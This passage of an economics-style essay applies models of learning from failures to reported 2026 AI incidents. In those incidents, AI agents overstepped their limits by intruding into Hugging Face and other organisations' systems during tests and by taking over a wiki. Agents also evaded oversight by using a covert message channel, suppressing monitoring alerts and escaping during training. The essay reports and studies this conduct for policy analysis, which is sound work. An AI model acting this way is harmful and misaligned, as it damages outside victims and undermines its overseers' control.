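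Over time, people can gain protection against a danger as well as evidence about it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, development and safety research. A regulator wants to guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay. Whether this is possible depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

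In Gan's main scenario, safety research has to reduce the final system's risk by a factor of about 57. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months even if the company does nothing else, and the deadline allows 30 months for all development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company could not keep both promises under any policy. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimates from data.

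Gan's model also makes delay risky, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model a sector that waits cannot do any damage. An existing AI system in Gan's model may cause a catastrophe in any month that it remains in use. Slower development adds such months and does not by itself reduce the danger of creating a stronger system. A pause therefore has to produce enough useful safety research to make up for the additional exposure.

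### A first failure that leaves nobody to respond

Learning from a failure is useful only if somebody can act on it afterwards. Suppose, as another new illustration, that the first breakdown of any machine in the running example ruins every user, at a cost to each equivalent to 100. If N users run the machine until that happens, the expected cost to each is

100pN / (N + 1).

The safe option still costs 2, so the cutoff is 0.040 for one user, 0.030 for two and 0.022 for ten. Unlike in the original example, the cutoff falls as the group grows, because more machines only make the disaster happen sooner.

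The right to stop, which was worth so much in the original example, is now worth nothing, because no evidence the users receive after starting can change what they do. If no machine fails, they carry on as planned, and if one does, they have no decision left to make. So starting the machine is simply a bet on whether it is good. The users rightly become more confident as time passes without a failure, but they have to take the risk to get that evidence.

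Making the users pay for the damage would not solve this problem, because they already bear it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the same distinction in a model of competition to build highly capable AI. Firms usually ignore harm that others bear, but in this model the catastrophe falls on all the competitors alike. A fine after the catastrophe would also come too late, so any charge would have to be imposed beforehand, like Acemoglu and Lensman's tax.

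Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design programs that learn by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any mistake. In their example, a learner must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, no method can guarantee a good result. Some measures of success hide this problem because they judge the learner only on what it does after its mistake. A learner that has chosen the bad action then counts as successful, since nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

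Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that its average performance can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. They assume that what is safe in one situation is a reasonable guide to what is safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's advice is worth following, as a surgeon's would be for a surgical robot. There may be no such mentor for a new technology whose worst failure nobody has yet seen.

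## The AI incidents of 2026 as breakdowns

In 2026, several AI companies reported that models under their control had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The damage was limited enough that everyone could respond afterwards, so these incidents are a second real case, alongside the 787 batteries.

In the breakdown models' terms, the users are AI developers. The risky option is to let highly capable AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) run under the existing controls, and the safe option is to delay such runs until the controls are stronger. A breakdown is an intrusion into somebody else's system. The main intrusions happened in tests that developers ran without the safeguards of their public products, to measure what the models could do. Airbus's test flights made a battery failure less harmful, whereas these tests made an intrusion more likely,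 since both OpenAI and Anthropic believe their public safeguards would have stopped the intrusions.

### What happened, and who knew when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement, according to its technical report on the incident, and it told the public the next day.

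Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

In spring, OpenAI agents had also filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of posts. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

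| Incident | When it occurred | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Intrusion: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two victims: from 27 July; public: 30 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public | 4 September |
| OpenAI model uses an access key without permission | By 25 May | 25 May | 16 September |
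| A researcher's AI tool copies customer data from WorkOS | From 25 October | Date not public | WorkOS: 30 October |

The access-key case is one of six that OpenAI published on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August for several of them, so the public learned of these five to sixteen weeks later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. In November, Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) described the WorkOS case, which involved an independent security researcher who came forward afterwards. Dangerous testing is therefore not confined to the large developers.

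Users in the models see each failure as soon as it happens. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest intrusions and then six days to publish them, so nearly all of the delay came before the company knew. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to tell anyone, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

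A company can also fail to put its own evidence together. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. OpenAI now says some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

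Continuing after an inconclusive failure can be right, as it was for two users whose belief had risen only to 0.09. But that calculation uses all the evidence a user has. OpenAI's evidence was divided among several teams, and no single belief p described what the company knew.

### How much silence is worth when failures stay private

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 of these incidents public by then, according to the summary of the complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked someone, and no court has tested the allegations.

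If outsiders hear of only a third of all failures, they learn much less from silence. In the running example, when one user goes a full period without a failure, the belief falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Such an outside observer who hears of no failure should lower it only to 0.32.

Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to how often failures happen. Anthropic's April incidents became public in July because the company searched for them then. A cluster of announcements in late summer may therefore reflect more searching, more failures or both.

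Outsiders also cannot see how much each developer uses the risky option. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same test and hit the same organisation, so they are not independent. California's figure of more than 80 does not include the number of runs, so a rival cannot tell whether OpenAI's agents fail more often than others, whether OpenAI runs more of them, or whether it has searched harder for failures.

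### Reacting to one's own failure and to a rival's

OpenAI stopped the security test on 20 July and reduced its research systems' internet access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. It also stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it then reviewed these workloads one by one before letting them resume.

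OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. The company held back larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements. Some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September.

OpenAI disclosed its failure on 21 July, and Anthropic says this disclosure prompted it to start a review two days later. On the first day, reviewers found signs that Claude had reached the internet, so Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations (tests of a model's hacking ability).

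This is the clearest case in the record of one developer learning from another's breakdown. Anthropic learned where to look in its existing records, which had contained the evidence since April. The models leave out this kind of learning. In Keller and Rady's model, users change their belief when a neighbour fails and then decide how much to use the machine.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August it had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations with new controls, and most of the training. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for review.

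The companies' accounts do not support several connections that the dates alone would suggest. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April because flawed environments were arriving faster than it could check them. The earliest intrusions also took place in April, but Anthropic did not learn of them until July. OpenAI delayed Astra in August, soon after the Hugging Face incident, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to Astra's own hacking ability and notes that Astra took no part in the intrusion.

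The developers stopped, strengthened their controls and started again, much as Boeing did with its batteries, so none of these pauses was the lasting switch to the safe option in the models. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK reported, alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. It also alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

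### Do all developers have the same problem?

If every developer's systems were equally safe or unsafe, developers would learn as much from each other's failures as from their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have described the similarities differently, and each had an interest in the comparison it chose. In July, Anthropic stressed that its models had gone through an open connection, left by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). In November, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported.

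By the end of August, Anthropic had moved towards the view that the problem was shared. It now listed two alignment failures alongside the operational one. Its models had explained away signs that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some evidence of a common cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, this model tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

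If the result holds outside simulations, developers who train models this way share the danger, but its size depends on how well each one finds and removes the faulty environments. Quality would then be only partly shared, and developers would influence it.

### A new model starts a new record

The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued after recognising that its target was real. The next, Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. The newest concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

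OpenAI ran a more systematic test, with planted targets meant to induce a model to cheat on difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July intrusion, went after them in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra avoids one known kind of failure, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for, and Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

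Changes between versions limit how much a developer can learn from a period without failures. Suppose a new version in the running example has a 50% chance of sharing the old one's quality, and otherwise users start again from a belief of 0.40. If a period without failures lowered the belief from 0.40 to 0.20, the new version's arrival raises it to 0.30, which undoes half the reduction.

Frequent replacement also makes experiments less worthwhile. If each version lasts one period on average and users learn nothing from it about the next, replacement affects their decision in the same way as raising the discount rate from 1 to 2. A lone user's cutoff falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and the efficient cutoff for two users falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If versions last only a tenth of a period, the lone user's cutoff is 0.27, hardly above the myopic 0.25, because the user has little time to use what they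 have learned.

A lack of observed breakdowns may also become harder to interpret from one version to the next. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If a newer model sets off fewer alarms, the developer has to find out whether it fails less often or the monitors are missing more of its failures.

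### Who bears the cost

Hugging Face, the owners of the other systems and the people whose data they held suffered the direct harm. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's July incident had affected four other services. OpenAI was harmed as well, and says that the new security requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody has published figures that would allow a comparison between the harm to OpenAI and the harm to others.

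California argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against unsafe experiments. The state is asking the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky ones. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size. Courts may count violations differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models could cost it far more.

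Developers may be like the two firms that paid for half the damage and tested too much, but the share of the damage that developers bear is unknown. It depends partly on lawsuits that have just begun.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority. OpenAI and other developers have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice, which adds specific deadlines to the AI Act's general duty to report.

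| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
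| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The same as under the Act | Voluntary |

The models assume that others learn of a failure soon after it happens. These duties bring that assumption somewhat closer to the truth, but the deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or realises what it was. Anthropic published its findings six days after discovering the intrusions and OpenAI one day after, so a 15-day limit would not have changed either date. It also could not have shortened the three months in which Anthropic did not know about the intrusions.

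The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these. The EU code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

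Reporting an incident to an authority also does little to alert other developers quickly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law and provides for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A regulator could use the reports to decide when to intervene, but a rival would learn little from them in time to check its own systems. After OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic checked its systems within days.

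The incident rules do not require developers to report how much they run their models, so the amount of use would stay hidden. The closest requirement is in another part of SB 53, which has large developers regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but a summary of risks does not show how many times a model was run. The reporting duties also leave the losses from an incident with whoever suffered them.

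In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI goes further than the laws by promising to publish less serious cases as well, even before it has fixed the problem. The six cases published with the framework contain information that rivals can use. But OpenAI decides what to include, and it says the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Too much testing or too little

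Of the existing models, Bonatti and Hörner's comes closest to these events because it allows use to be hidden. But the failures were inconclusive, a case they considered intractable. To fit the record, a model would also need failures that stay private for a time, quality that is only partly shared and changes with each version, and damage to outsiders. Nobody has solved a model with all these features, so the cutoffs calculated for the running example can't serve as estimates for AI.

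Bonatti and Hörner expect disagreement to grow when use is hidden and failures are inconclusive, and AI executives do disagree. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down, while those of Meta and Nvidia argued for continued rapid development. Private experience with their own systems might explain the disagreement, but their different commercial interests would explain it just as well.

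The incidents do not prove that developers run too many risky tests, because a large group can be right to start a trial that will probably end in a failure. The pauses do not prove that developers are cautious enough either, since a company that bears part of the damage may start too early and still stop after a failure.

The basic model's main prediction is that users who decide separately test too little and would test more if they coordinated. Anthropic's statement that the world would benefit from a coordinated mechanism for pacing AI development is one piece of evidence against this, because it suggests that the company expects developers deciding alone to go too fast. They might do so if outsiders bear much of the damage, or if developers fear losing ground to competitors, a motive that the breakdown models leave out. But a company may also favour such a mechanism because it would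 hold back its rivals. To judge whether there is too much testing, an outsider would need to know how much the intrusions harmed their victims, what society loses when a run is delayed, and how many runs each developer carries out.
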